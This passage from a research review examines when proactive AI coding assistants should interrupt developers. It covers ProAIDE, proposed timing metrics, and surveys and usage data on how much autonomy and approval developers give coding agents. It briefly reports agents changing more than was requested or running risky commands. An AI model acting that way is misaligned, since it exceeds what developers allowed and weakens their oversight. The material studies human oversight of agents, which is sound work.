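The counts of disruptions only partly support this. Pu and colleagues counted a disruption when someone turned to an unrequested intervention, found it unhelpful and dismissed or reversed it. Eighteen disruptions, or 32.7 percent, happened during implementation, although the paper says that most did. Implementation also accounted for 38.2 percent of all interactions. The paper's percentages imply that about one in 21 interactions during implementation was a disruption, compared with one in 66 during debugging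 and one in 11 during the remaining stages, which were mainly planning, reading and tidying code. These rates are crude because the interactions include conversations that the programmer started. They support offering help during debugging, but they don't show that implementation in particular is the time to stay quiet.

Participants also disagreed about whether they wanted help at particular stages. Three welcomed feedback after an error, but two didn't want it because they feared the agent would introduce more errors. Pu and colleagues therefore suggest letting users specify what help they want at each stage. This seems more promising than a fixed schedule, although the assistant would have to recognise the stage correctly.

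They also recommend matching the agent's visibility to the importance of what it does. An edit to the code should be easy to notice, while a corrected typo may need only the red underline that many editors already use.

### Timing, frequency and visibility

Codellaborator provides more evidence about timing than Chen and colleagues' assistant, because Pu and colleagues recorded what happened after each trigger. But they didn't randomise when the agent spoke. A pasted block of code gives the agent something to check, while a finished block often led to little more than an acknowledgement, so the two triggers differed in what the agent had to offer as well as in timing. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to show the same suggestion at randomly chosen moments.

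Both assistants treat a pause as a chance to offer help, which now looks doubtful. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, recorded the editor activity of 1,246 professional developers over three days. The gaps between actions clustered around a tenth of a second and around tens of seconds. Long pauses are therefore normal in programming, and a pause of five or even 30 seconds is weak evidence that someone needs help. Cursor movements and selections made up about 40 percent of the recorded actions, so a selection is weak evidence too. Offering help at the end of a subtask has better support. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, professional developers also responded best at such points and interpreted unrequested suggestions faster, although switching between different places to talk to the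 AI distracted them.

Only Chen and colleagues compared two frequency settings, and there seems to be no direct replication. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite the 90 and 47 percent figures as a contrast between a "state-aware" assistant and a persistent one. This is misleading because both versions used timers that tracked what the programmer was doing. Other evidence suggests that waiting can help. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) presents a system, used by real developers, that adjusts the delay before a suggestion according to how they respond. Bui and Evangelopoulos report that feedback-based delays of this kind raised acceptance from 4.9 to 18.6 percent over two months.

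But some people want a faster assistant. *ProactiveVA* (2025) tested an agent that helps people explore data in charts and has a slider for how long it waits before stepping in. Six users cut the wait from three seconds to one second, and only one user changed it back. Chen and colleagues' participants asked for a frequency control, which CodingGenie lacks and which would suit both kinds of user.

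*It Felt a Bit Eerie* (Yin, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of presence cues, though it studied writing rather than programming. In it, 48 people wrote a short essay with an AI editor based on GPT-4o, with 16 people using each of three versions. One version made suggestions when the writer asked, another made them unasked, and the third made them unasked with a cursor that moved and typed like a person's. The version with unasked suggestions and no cursor got the lowest average score as a partner, 64.7, compared with 76.3 for suggestions on request and 77.4 for the version with the cursor. The cursor's advantage was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), but it was in the same direction as the difference in Pu and colleagues' averages.

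The writers said the cursor helped them see where the AI was working, but several felt watched, and some stopped mid-sentence to see what it would do. The cursor's movements were also simulated. The model receives the whole text at once rather than reading it line by line, so the cursor can mislead people about how the model produced the suggestion. A highlight on the lines the agent is about to change would show where it is working without imitating a person.

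The wording of a suggestion can also affect users' sense of control. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), participants said that suggestions phrased as questions left the decision to them. One objected that hinting at something missing is no use without identifying it.

Newer models should make fewer mistakes than the ones in these two experiments, but they still have to work out what the programmer wants. Li and colleagues tested how well models could predict this from recorded editor activity. The best model without further help, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on its first attempt 13.57 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 reached 35.57 percent when it could search the codebase, but it made an average of 23 tool calls per prediction, compared with CodingGenie's single request. Stronger models have appeared since then, and a suggestion can be useful without matching the programmer's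 own plan, as when it points out a bug she hasn't noticed. But an agent that edited the file based on GPT-5.4's predictions would have been wrong about two times in three, which is a good reason to let the programmer decide whether to accept changes she didn't request.

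## ProAIDE: when professional developers respond to unrequested suggestions

Both laboratory experiments used short Python tasks that the researchers had chosen. Nadine Kuo and three colleagues instead watched professional developers do their own work, in 12 programming languages. They built ProAIDE, a feature that offers unrequested suggestions, into Fleet, a code editor from the software company JetBrains. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* reports how developers responded over five days in May and June 2025. (Fleet has since disappeared. According to JetBrains' *The Future of Fleet* (2025), the company stopped distributing it that December and turned it into Air, an environment for delegating work to agents.)

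### From a banner to a change in the code

ProAIDE only suggests ways to improve code quality, such as handling an error or removing repetition. Two of its three triggers involve "Edit Code", a Fleet command that lets a developer select code and tell the AI how to change it.

The first trigger is an ambiguous prompt. If the developer's instruction is at least 15 characters long, GPT-4o checks whether it is vague ("make this better"), lacks necessary detail or mentions variables that don't exist. The second is a declined edit. When the developer rejects what "Edit Code" produced, ProAIDE offers an explanation or an alternative, on the assumption that she still needs help. The third is a completed commit. When she saves a finished set of changes to the project's history, ProAIDE offers to review them.

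After any of these events, the developer sees a small banner or notification, which she can open, close or ignore. Opening it starts a chat containing several suggestions, each with a title, a short explanation and some code. If she presses "Apply", the change appears in her file as a diff, which she can accept or reject as a whole or piece by piece. She therefore agrees three times before she keeps any code: to see the suggestions, to try one and to keep the result.

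### What seven developers changed

*Proactive AI in IDEs* (Kuo, 2025), a master's thesis on the same project, describes an early version of ProAIDE that had fewer steps and opened the chat by itself. Seven JetBrains developers tried it in hour-long sessions, thinking aloud as they worked, and generally found this intrusive. Kuo added the banner so that developers could decide whether to open the chat.

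The developers also said they often turned down a suggestion because they had moved on to another task, not because they disapproved of it. One treated writing code and optimising it as separate steps and wanted a review only once the code felt ready, which supported offering help after a commit. Another found a large patch "too risky to accept all at once", so Kuo split the suggestions into smaller patches. The "Apply" button also came from these sessions, because developers wanted to inspect a change before it reached their file. The button also saved money, since applying a suggestion requires another request to a language model.

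Some earlier suggestions were generic, and others repeated what the developer had already tried. The final version therefore gives the model the developer's original request and tells it to avoid repetition.

### Opening the chat is not accepting the code

Fifteen developers completed the study and its surveys. The usage logs cover 18 machines because three more people used ProAIDE but didn't finish the study. ProAIDE offered help 229 times.

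| Trigger | Where the offer appeared | Offers | Developer opened the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | Near the cursor | 35 | 46% |
| Declined AI edit | Near the cursor | 39 | 31% |
| Completed commit | Corner of the window | 155 | 52% |

Developers actively dismissed 62 percent of the offers that followed a declined edit. After an ambiguous prompt, they dismissed 23 percent and ignored 31 percent.

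Kuo and colleagues call opening the chat "engagement", and they sometimes describe the offers after commits as more readily accepted. But a developer who opens the chat has only agreed to look at suggestions she hasn't seen yet. We can infer from her click that the offer interested her, though we can't judge the quality of the code from either a click or a dismissal.

A rough estimate from the logs is that developers took code from fewer than a third of the chats they opened, or about one in seven of all offers. The percentages in the table imply that they opened about 109 chats, and Kuo and colleagues timed 33 cases in which a developer accepted or copied code from such a chat. The estimate assumes that each case came from a different chat, so the share could be lower. It could also be a little higher, because Kuo and colleagues discarded responses that took longer than ten minutes. Developers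 may also rewrite or delete code after copying it.

In the surveys, about two thirds of the 15 participants thought the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27 percent considered them reliable and 47 percent felt comfortable accepting them. Kuo encouraged participants to use GPT-4o, and newer models would probably make more reliable suggestions.

### Were unrequested suggestions easier to understand?

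Developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to accept or copy code that ProAIDE offered, compared with 101.4 seconds for code from chats they started themselves. Kuo and colleagues conclude that well-timed suggestions are easier to interpret.

The requested and unrequested code differed, though. Of the 50 requested cases, 21 were example snippets, which the developer has to adapt to her own file. Only five of the 33 unrequested cases were example snippets, and the rest were patches she could apply directly. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that this probably contributed to the gap. People may also save their harder questions for chats they start themselves.

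The averages leave out every suggestion developers rejected and the time they spent on unwanted banners. A feature could therefore score well on this measure while wasting a lot of developers' time. Quick acceptance is also hard to interpret, since a developer who accepts within 45 seconds may have understood the patch quickly or barely read it.

The statistical test also doesn't suit the data. Kuo and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.0016) from a test designed for paired measurements, such as two times from the same person. To get equal numbers, they drew 33 of the 50 requested cases at random, which doesn't produce real pairs. The difference is large enough that it may well remain significant under a more suitable test, but that would still not show that timing caused it.

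### Did timing make the difference?

Kuo and colleagues attribute the pattern of engagement to timing. Like Pu and colleagues, they draw on research into interruptions. They argue that a developer who has just committed her code no longer has to keep it all in her head, so she has attention to spare for a review. Participant P5 described being "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code".

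Interruption is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't fit the offers made after ambiguous prompts well. Those also interrupt a developer in the middle of a task, yet developers opened the chat 46 percent of the time, almost as often as after commits (52 percent). If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time. The offers that did badly came after declined edits, so the refusal may matter more than the interruption.

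A developer who has just rejected the AI's work has good reason not to want more of it. P3 said these offers felt "like advertisement". Many of the dismissals also came while a chat was already open, when an offer to open one is of little use. By contrast, the notification after a commit offered a review, a familiar step at that point, and its button was labeled with exactly what it would do. Kuo also made the suggestions themselves more prescriptive after commits and more exploratory after the other two triggers.

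The position of the offer could also have affected the figures. Developers can easily ignore a notification in the corner, but a banner next to the cursor is in the way until they close it, so the dismissal rate may partly reflect developers clearing the banner out of the way.

The study's incentives and instructions could also have raised engagement. Participants received a $150 gift card or a year's JetBrains subscription for filling in a survey on five different days, and the editor prompted them to fill it in five minutes after they used one of the features. The instructions asked them to use "Edit Code" and to commit code, and some may have opened a review because they knew the study was about reviews.

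The study had so few participants that a single irritated developer could account for many of the dismissals, and the 39 declined edits amount to only about two per machine. Kuo and colleagues report that engagement stayed stable over the five days, which they take as evidence that it wasn't due only to novelty. But the number of active machines fell from 18 to eight, and the people who kept using ProAIDE were probably the ones who liked it.

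Other studies give mixed evidence on whether an assistant should wait for a boundary in the work. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, participants ignored about half the offers that came after they finished a block of code, which is also a boundary. Oh and colleagues provide better support for waiting. Their 30 participants often rejected help that competed with what they were doing but accepted it when the agent scheduled it for a period of inactivity, even if the result needed correction. They tended to prefer the delay even when immediate help wouldn't have used up resources or endangered a deadline. However, they were responding to written scenarios, where it is easier to accept a delay than it would be to deal with an old suggestion the next morning.

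A direct test would delay half the offers that follow declined edits until the developer's next commit. If developers opened the delayed offers much more often than the others, timing would be the likely reason. For now, the safest lesson is only that an assistant shouldn't respond to a refusal by immediately offering more help.

### One developer's courtesy is another's extra click

The participants wanted different amounts of control. P5 preferred to call up help with a keyboard shortcut, and P12 liked the confirmation buttons. P15 wanted the assistant to move a failed edit into the chat "without even asking me", which the seven developers in the earlier sessions had found intrusive.

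P15 also complained that suggestions were not always necessary and that dismissing the dialog was annoying. This complaint is consistent with P15's other wish, because the banner requires a click either to get the help or to dismiss it. P15 may have objected more to being asked than to the help itself. Nothing suggests that P15 also wanted the assistant to change the code without asking, so the setting for opening the chat should be separate from the one for applying patches.

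P5 is just as hard to place on a single scale, because P5 asked for both shortcuts and a review that starts automatically after any commit. P10 wanted to extend the reviews to any change in Git, the system that records a project's history.

Developers also disagreed about how much a suggestion should include. P3 asked for detailed comments, while P15 wanted only the code, with no explanation. P11 was frustrated when the chat showed a small part of the file instead of a complete fix, although the earlier developers had asked for smaller patches. P4 wanted to choose the kind of suggestion, such as performance, readability or security.

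Kuo and colleagues recommend letting developers set the timing, frequency and type of suggestions, and having the assistant learn from how they respond. GitHub Copilot already has a setting for how readily it makes suggestions in the editor, which Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026) describe in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*. They added it because some developers wanted fewer suggestions and others wanted more. The ProAIDE study had fifteen participants, too few to connect such preferences with experience or role.

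### Three levels of proactivity

Engagement is a poor measure of unrequested help, partly because it ignores the times when an assistant was right to say nothing, but there is no agreed alternative. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of always-on assistants such as those in smart glasses, contrasts them with health apps. Health app researchers can randomise when the app prompts someone and then check an established short-term outcome. The survey finds no such outcome for general assistants.

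Bui and Evangelopoulos, who work at Google Labs, proposed a way to fill this gap for coding agents in May 2026. They first distinguish three levels of proactivity:

- A reactive agent runs only when the developer asks it to.
- A scheduled agent runs at set times or after predefined events. It may filter or rank what it finds, but it doesn't learn when a particular developer is willing to be interrupted.
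- A situation-aware agent monitors events continuously, weighs the benefit of each possible action against the cost of interrupting, and adjusts to the developer's responses.

By these definitions, ProAIDE is a scheduled agent because predefined events trigger its suggestions, even though it doesn't run at set times. It keeps showing banners after declined edits, no matter how many the developer has dismissed. Bui and Evangelopoulos put four of the five deployed agents they examined at the same level, including Google's own Jules, and the fifth at the reactive level.

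A situation-aware agent would choose the action with the highest net value:

net value = expected benefit to the developer − cost of interrupting her now

Both quantities depend on what the agent has learned about the developer. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which developers interrupted while fixing a bug needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover, and those interrupted during work on architecture or security needed 30 to 60 minutes.

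In their main example, a payment company announces that it will retire an old version of its interface in two weeks. The developer is busy with an unrelated incident and no tests are failing, so the agent stays silent. Later, she starts editing the checkout code, warnings appear in the automated tests and her team discusses migrating that week, so the announcement is now worth mentioning. A fixed trigger on the announcement would have interrupted her too early, and ProAIDE's three triggers wouldn't have responded to it.

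### Three measures, applied to one suggestion

The example below applies the measures to a real suggestion from the ProAIDE study, but the scores are invented. P5 had followed a library's own guide and hadn't noticed that loading an asset, such as an image, could cause an error. ProAIDE pointed this out. Suppose it did so in a review after a commit.

**Insight Decision Quality (IDQ)** measures whether the agent chose the right action at the right time. Reviewers look at a series of moments and decide what the agent should have done at each one, which may have been to stay silent. They then give the agent's actual choice a score *s* from 0 to 1, with partial credit for reasonable alternatives. IDQ is the average over all *T* moments:

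IDQ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T

Suppose the reviewers examine four moments in P5's afternoon. ProAIDE rightly stays silent during two (1 point each), shows an unwelcome banner after a declined edit (0) and offers the useful review after the commit (1). Its IDQ is 3/4, or 0.75. If the reviewers thought the asset problem was urgent enough to raise before the commit, the review would score lower.

**Context Grounding Score (CGS)** measures whether the agent supports what it shows with the right evidence. Reviewers list the facts that matter and compare them with the facts the agent used. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that are on the reviewers' list, and recall is the share of the list that the agent found. The F1 score combines them:

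F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reviewers might list three facts: the line that loads the asset, the documentation showing that this call can fail, and the lack of code to handle the failure. If ProAIDE cites the first and third facts and nothing irrelevant, its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 score is 0.8. The suggestion would instead score 0 if its message made any factual claim that the evidence didn't support, such as that the program had already crashed. CGS is the average score over all the insights the agent shows, so it would be 0.8 if this were the only one.

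**Learning Lift (LL)** measures whether feedback improves later decisions. Reviewers compare a version of the agent that learns from the developer's responses with a version that doesn't, at the same later moments:

LL = IDQ of the learning version − IDQ of the frozen version

A learning version that kept offering P5 reviews after commits but stopped showing banners after declined edits might score 1, compared with 0.75 for the frozen version, for an LL of 0.25. ProAIDE itself would have an LL of 0, because its triggers don't change with feedback.

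IDQ improves on the engagement rate because it rewards silence and penalises missed opportunities, but it depends heavily on the reviewers. P5 and P15 would disagree about the right action after a declined edit, and Bui and Evangelopoulos don't specify how much credit a second-best action should get. They propose allowing several correct answers and showing reviewers only what the agent could have known at the time.

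None of the three measures directly covers what happens after the developer accepts a suggestion, so a suggestion could score perfectly on timing and evidence and still cause problems when applied. P4 found some of ProAIDE's suggestions helpful, but applying them "messed up the code file", and P4 had to undo the changes and paste the code in by hand.

### Has anyone scored a system this way?

Bui and Evangelopoulos present no results, and there seem to be no published scores for any system on their three measures. Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* describes situation-aware agents as still being built.

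The closest attempt is a preliminary benchmark in Google's *Measuring What Matters with Jules*. The team took 705 bugs from Google's internal code and grouped related ones that engineers had fixed around the same time. For example, fixes for several timeout and network isolation bugs might share the goal of making a test environment more reliable. The team then tested whether an agent exploring the code could find the underlying problem. After one round of exploration, its insights averaged 4.5 out of 5 for relevance. On the benchmark's stricter measure, the agent had a correct insight among its top five 33 percent of the time after two rounds and 57 percent after three. The benchmark measures the quality of the agent's insights, but not its judgment about when to offer them.

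The ability to do useful work appears to be largely separate from the abilities to time it well and to go as far as the user wants. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models and agent software in Proactivity-Gym, a simulation in which agents assist artificial users over several days. Scores for doing useful work correlated only weakly with scores for timing (r = 0.31) and for going as far as the user wanted (r = 0.34). Even the strongest agents had difficulty postponing work that competed with the user's own.

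The same tests suggest caution about using language models as reviewers. When Oh and colleagues had models judge how much a user would trust an agent, the ratings mostly followed the quality of the work and changed fairly little when the agent went further than the user wanted, though human participants reacted sharply to that. Bui and Evangelopoulos would have models propose the labels for their benchmark and people audit them. The audit would therefore need to pay particular attention to cases where the agent did good work that the developer didn't want.

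## A survey of 203 developers: how preferences vary by person and by task

TableTalk's users disagreed about the accept button and ProAIDE's users disagreed about the banner, but neither study had enough participants to show which kinds of users prefer which design. Wu and colleagues surveyed a larger group in August and September 2026 and published the results in November. Their respondents already used coding agents and described their everyday work, which for many included production systems and confidential code.

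### From 583 submissions to 203

Wu and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn posts and referrals, which mostly reached developers in North America. To find others elsewhere, they used Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Participants could earn $6 for a valid response. The researchers screened the 583 submissions strictly because bots and language models can now fill in such surveys convincingly.

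Wu and colleagues used fixed rules to remove 122 submissions, including duplicates, failed attention checks and five whose respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. They removed another 251 for being suspiciously fast. Completion times in the LinkedIn group formed a fast cluster and a slow one, so they set the cutoff at 13 minutes, roughly where the two met. They then inspected 38 responses by hand and excluded seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

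The time limit removed two thirds of the LinkedIn responses that had passed the fixed rules and none of those from Prolific. It probably excluded some real developers who answer quickly. But the main estimates point in the same direction in both groups, so the limit is unlikely to have produced them. The 203 remaining developers are not a random sample. Nearly two thirds live in the United States, half use agents every day, and people who had given up on agents weren't eligible.

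### How much depends on the activity?

Respondents rated how much autonomy they give their agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Wu and colleagues count a 4 or 5 as high autonomy. Agents got high autonomy from 53 percent of respondents in testing and 51 percent in documentation, compared with 39 percent in security and compliance and 34 percent in planning. Answers also varied widely within each activity. For example, 12 percent of respondents supervised the agent closely in testing, and 13 percent let it work independently in planning.

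To compare the two sources of variation, Wu and colleagues fitted a model that splits each rating into four parts:

rating = overall average + developer effect + activity effect + remainder

The developer effect is how far one person's ratings tend to be above or below the average across all activities. The activity effect is how far everyone's ratings for one activity, such as testing, tend to be above or below that average. The remainder is the variation in ratings that neither effect accounts for.

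| Source of variation | Share of the variance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between developers | 27.6% | 22.7–32.7% |
| Differences between activities | 2.1% | 0.4–4.8% |
| Remainder | 70.3% | |

Differences between developers account for about 13 times as much of the variance in ratings as differences between activities. Because variance is measured in squared units, the typical difference between developers on the rating scale is about 3.6 times the typical difference between activities.

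The 2.1 percent covers only how activities differ on average across developers, so the task may still matter a lot to each developer. Suppose Ana rates testing 5 and planning 1 because she enjoys planning, while Ben rates testing 1 and planning 5 because his tests protect a payment system. Each developer averages 3, and so does each activity. The developer and activity effects would both be zero, and all the variation would be in the remainder, even though Ana and Ben decide entirely by task.

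Each respondent rated each activity only once, so the model can't separate such personal patterns from careless answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder may contain both. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help, because only the personal patterns should recur. The activities are also broad. A developer has to give "testing" a single rating, even if she would treat a unit test for a hobby project very differently from a test that touches a live database.

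Factors other than preference also contribute to the 27.6 percent. Some people favour high numbers on any scale. Many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project, which can make a developer's ratings more alike than her preferences are. In August, while the survey was running, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default from manual approval to an automatic mode on several subscription plans, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains. Claude Code was the coding agent respondents used most, so some of the differences between developers may come from their plans.

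The result is evidence against using a default that varies by activity but is the same for everyone. Letting each developer choose a setting for each activity could suit people much better, though these data can't show how much.

### What Microsoft's developers would accept

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, found more clearly that preferences vary by task. They asked 448 Microsoft developers to describe in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. Three language models sorted the answers into five levels by majority vote, and two researchers who independently coded a sample agreed closely with the models.

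| Level | What the AI does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and does the work |
| 2 | Suggests | Decides and does the work |
| 3 | Produces the work | Approves it before it takes effect |
| 4 | Decides and acts | Can veto |
| 5 | Decides and acts | Little or nothing |

The median answer was level 3, an agent with an acceptance control. Higher levels, where approval is optional or unnecessary, accounted for 26 percent of the answers.

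Developers' odds of accepting a higher level of proactivity were 67 percent higher for Choudhuri and colleagues' combined category of testing, code review and security than for development work such as coding and fixing bugs. Compared with development work, the odds were 58 percent lower for design and planning and 67 percent lower for a category that includes mentoring, learning and communication. One participant, P10, thought AI "can support but shouldn't lead" in planning because a mistake there can derail a whole project.

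The result for security seems to contradict the findings of Wu and colleagues, whose respondents gave agents little autonomy on security tasks. The participants' comments largely explain the difference. These developers would let AI generate tests and run security scans, but they wanted to keep control of code review and the security assessment before a change is merged. A single setting for "security" would be too coarse for them.

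The two surveys' findings about how people differ are also more alike than their main conclusions suggest. In Choudhuri and colleagues' model, task type and all the measured attitudes and traits together explained 7 percent of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding unmeasured differences between participants raised this to 49 percent. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because one answer could mention several tasks and so produce several similar ratings. Still, most of the difference between these developers came from characteristics the researchers hadn't measured.

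Choudhuri and colleagues found some reasons for the differences. Participants who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work (level 3 or higher). Those who identified strongly with a task were less willing to give up the approval step, while those who found a task demanding were more willing. They conclude that accountability determines whether developers let AI act, and that identity and demand determine whether they let it decide.

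The evidence does not support so sharp a division. A one-standard-deviation increase in accountability multiplied the odds of letting AI produce the work by 0.82 (95 percent interval 0.70–0.98) and the odds of giving up approval by 0.91 (0.76–1.09). Only the first is statistically significant, but the intervals overlap so much that accountability may matter about equally in both cases. P120's explanation also applies to both: "marking my approval puts my name on it". Someone who thinks this way may want an accept button even when she expects the agent to be right, because the button also assigns responsibility.

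Part of the remaining disagreement between the surveys may come from their questions. The Microsoft developers described what they would accept in the next few years, while Wu and colleagues asked what people currently do. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than the stakes of each task.

### When developers want the agent to check in

Wu and colleagues also asked respondents when an agent should pause. Sixty-five percent wanted it to check in before changing code that was critical, security-sensitive or running in production, and 57 percent wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

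The developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or changed more than requested (51 percent). Only 34 percent intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Developers who gave a particular reason for intervening were often more likely to want a related check-in:

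| Reason for intervening | Check-in wanted | Developers who gave this reason | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task | When instructions are ambiguous | 66% | 40% |
| It changed more than requested | When it departs from the original plan | 59% | 34% |
| It used too much time or money | When time or usage exceeds expectations | 63% | 20% |

Wu and colleagues tested 70 such pairs and found 14 significant associations, including these three. They conclude that developers want agents to pause where they have seen agents go wrong.

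That explanation doesn't work as well for the most popular check-in, the one before critical changes. Intervening to stop a risky command was not significantly associated with any check-in preference. People may want to approve a change to a production system because of the damage it could do, even if they have never seen an agent get one wrong. An agent that learned when to ask from only a developer's past corrections could therefore miss the rare cases when she most wants to be asked.

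Approval prompts are also a poor way to fix misunderstandings, because each command an agent runs may be safe even if it is building the wrong feature. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start.

Usage data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) show a similar pattern. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35 percent of the time, but to seek approval or confirmation only 11 percent of the time. It also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic warns that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

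### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Just over half of Wu and colleagues' respondents (105 people) said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of these, 61 percent also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other respondents. The difference could easily be due to chance, although the survey could also have been too small to detect a real one.

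The 61 percent is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes every developer who often approved at least one of the seven types of action Wu and colleagues listed without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or other external services. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be reasonable. Doing so is much harder to defend when the action is reading passwords.

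Developers who reported giving their agents more autonomy also tended to report examining approval requests less closely. Wu and colleagues found this association in 48 of 77 combinations of activity and action type, with weak to moderate correlations between 0.16 and 0.43. These developers were no more likely to report using safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access.

Developers who inspected diffs were an exception. They less often approved four types of action without close review: reading sensitive files, accessing personal or confidential data, changing production configurations, and running destructive or privileged commands. Diffs may help by giving developers something concrete to check, but it may be that cautious people both inspect diffs and review these actions closely. Wu and colleagues propose that agents preview what an action will change, and leave future experiments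 to test whether this improves people's decisions.

Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who weren't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless, since people who approve freely may also run into more incidents.

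All these findings are associations between self-reports, and few people know exactly how closely they read a prompt. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask about allowlists, which let developers approve certain commands in advance. A developer with a long allowlist sees mostly unfamiliar requests, so approving one at a glance means something different for her than for someone who must approve every file search.

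Many respondents wanted protection that doesn't depend on reading approval prompts. In 175 answers about what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, two thirds mentioned reliability, and 59 percent mentioned limiting what the agent can do, seeing what it does or undoing its mistakes. One respondent called this "bounded, observable and reversible" autonomy.

### Experienced users switch off approvals and interrupt more

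Anthropic's usage data show what people do rather than what they report. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5 percent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts.)

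Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step, while experienced users let it work and intervene when something goes wrong. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' survey, in which 57 percent said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

But more interruptions don't necessarily mean more vigilance. A user who is asked to approve every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt. Once she turns the prompts off, she has to interrupt it instead, so interruptions would increase even if she paid no more attention than before. We also can't tell from the logs whether she was watching during the 91 percent of turns she didn't interrupt.

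The rise in automatic approval has several possible causes too. Claude Code required manual approval by default when Anthropic collected the data, so some users may have needed time to find the setting that suited them. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start. To rule out this second explanation, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time and account for those who left.

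### Screen-reader programmers choose between Ask, Edit and Agent

Some programmers have to work much harder than others to check an agent's changes. *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 people who program with screen readers, which turn the contents of the screen into speech or braille. The participants used GitHub Copilot, which then had three chat modes. Ask mode answered questions and suggested code but didn't modify files without explicit confirmation. Edit mode applied changes to files, and Agent mode planned and carried out whole tasks, including running commands.

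In a first session with a set task, participants used Agent mode most. After two weeks of using Copilot in their own work, 15 participants returned, of whom 12 said they often used Ask mode, 10 Agent mode and 5 Edit mode. Chen, Qiu and colleagues see this as a growing desire for control. However, the first result is a count of uses during one task that participants had about an hour to finish, while the second is a count of people and covers everything they had done since, including learning and planning. The figures don't show that anyone moved away from Agent mode, which two thirds still used often.

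One participant, P11, discussed a plan in Ask mode before letting Copilot edit any files. P13 let Agent mode write code but not run commands, which suggests that editing and running commands should have separate permission settings. P10 preferred Edit mode because Agent mode was slow and did unnecessary work when P10 already knew which files to change. P6 avoided both modes that edit files and was "never sure if I've checked everything" when several blocks changed.

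Reviewing Copilot's output took participants nearly 12 of the 44 minutes they spent on programming activities, more than any other activity. A screen reader presents code in sequence, so its user can't glance down a coloured diff to see what changed. Accepting changes therefore takes her more effort, but mistakes she doesn't catch in review are also harder to find later. P6 liked a feature that changed only a selected piece of code and opened the differences automatically. Smaller changes may therefore help these programmers more than adding or removing approval prompts.

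### Programming skill, domain knowledge and experience with agents

In the TableTalk study, participant P15 suggested that long-time Excel users might want a different degree of proactivity, but there are several kinds of expertise. A veteran programmer may be new to agents, and an accountant who can't code may know exactly what a script for her accounts must do.

There is little support for a simple rule that ties an assistant's proactivity to the user's programming skill. Years of software experience did not significantly predict how much autonomy Choudhuri and colleagues' participants would accept. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced developers preferred to lead the conversation when brainstorming with agents, but this doesn't show that beginners differ.

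Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that more experienced developers accepted more code from the agent in Cursor, a code editor. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents*, a summary of the study in the RDEL newsletter, reports that 6.6 more years of work experience was associated with a 6 percent higher acceptance rate. With autocomplete, less experienced people accepted more. LeadDev reports that more experienced developers also asked the agent to plan or explain more often, so they may accept more code because they prepare the work better. These rates measure how often developers accept finished code, not how willing they are to let an agent act without permission.

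Skipping the accept step may also harm less skilled programmers more. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left the editing to them. The agent helped students complete the initial task, but they understood the code less well and were unprepared to extend it on their own. Automatically accepting edits was associated with lower comprehension, although students who were already struggling may have accepted more edits automatically. Students still preferred the agent. Professionals sometimes choose to work without an agent, and 51 percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents did so when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

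Domain knowledge seems to affect how much work people can hand over at once. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well each user understood the task. By this standard, the accountant above would be an expert, and a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would be a novice. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions by the agent, while an expert's led to 12.

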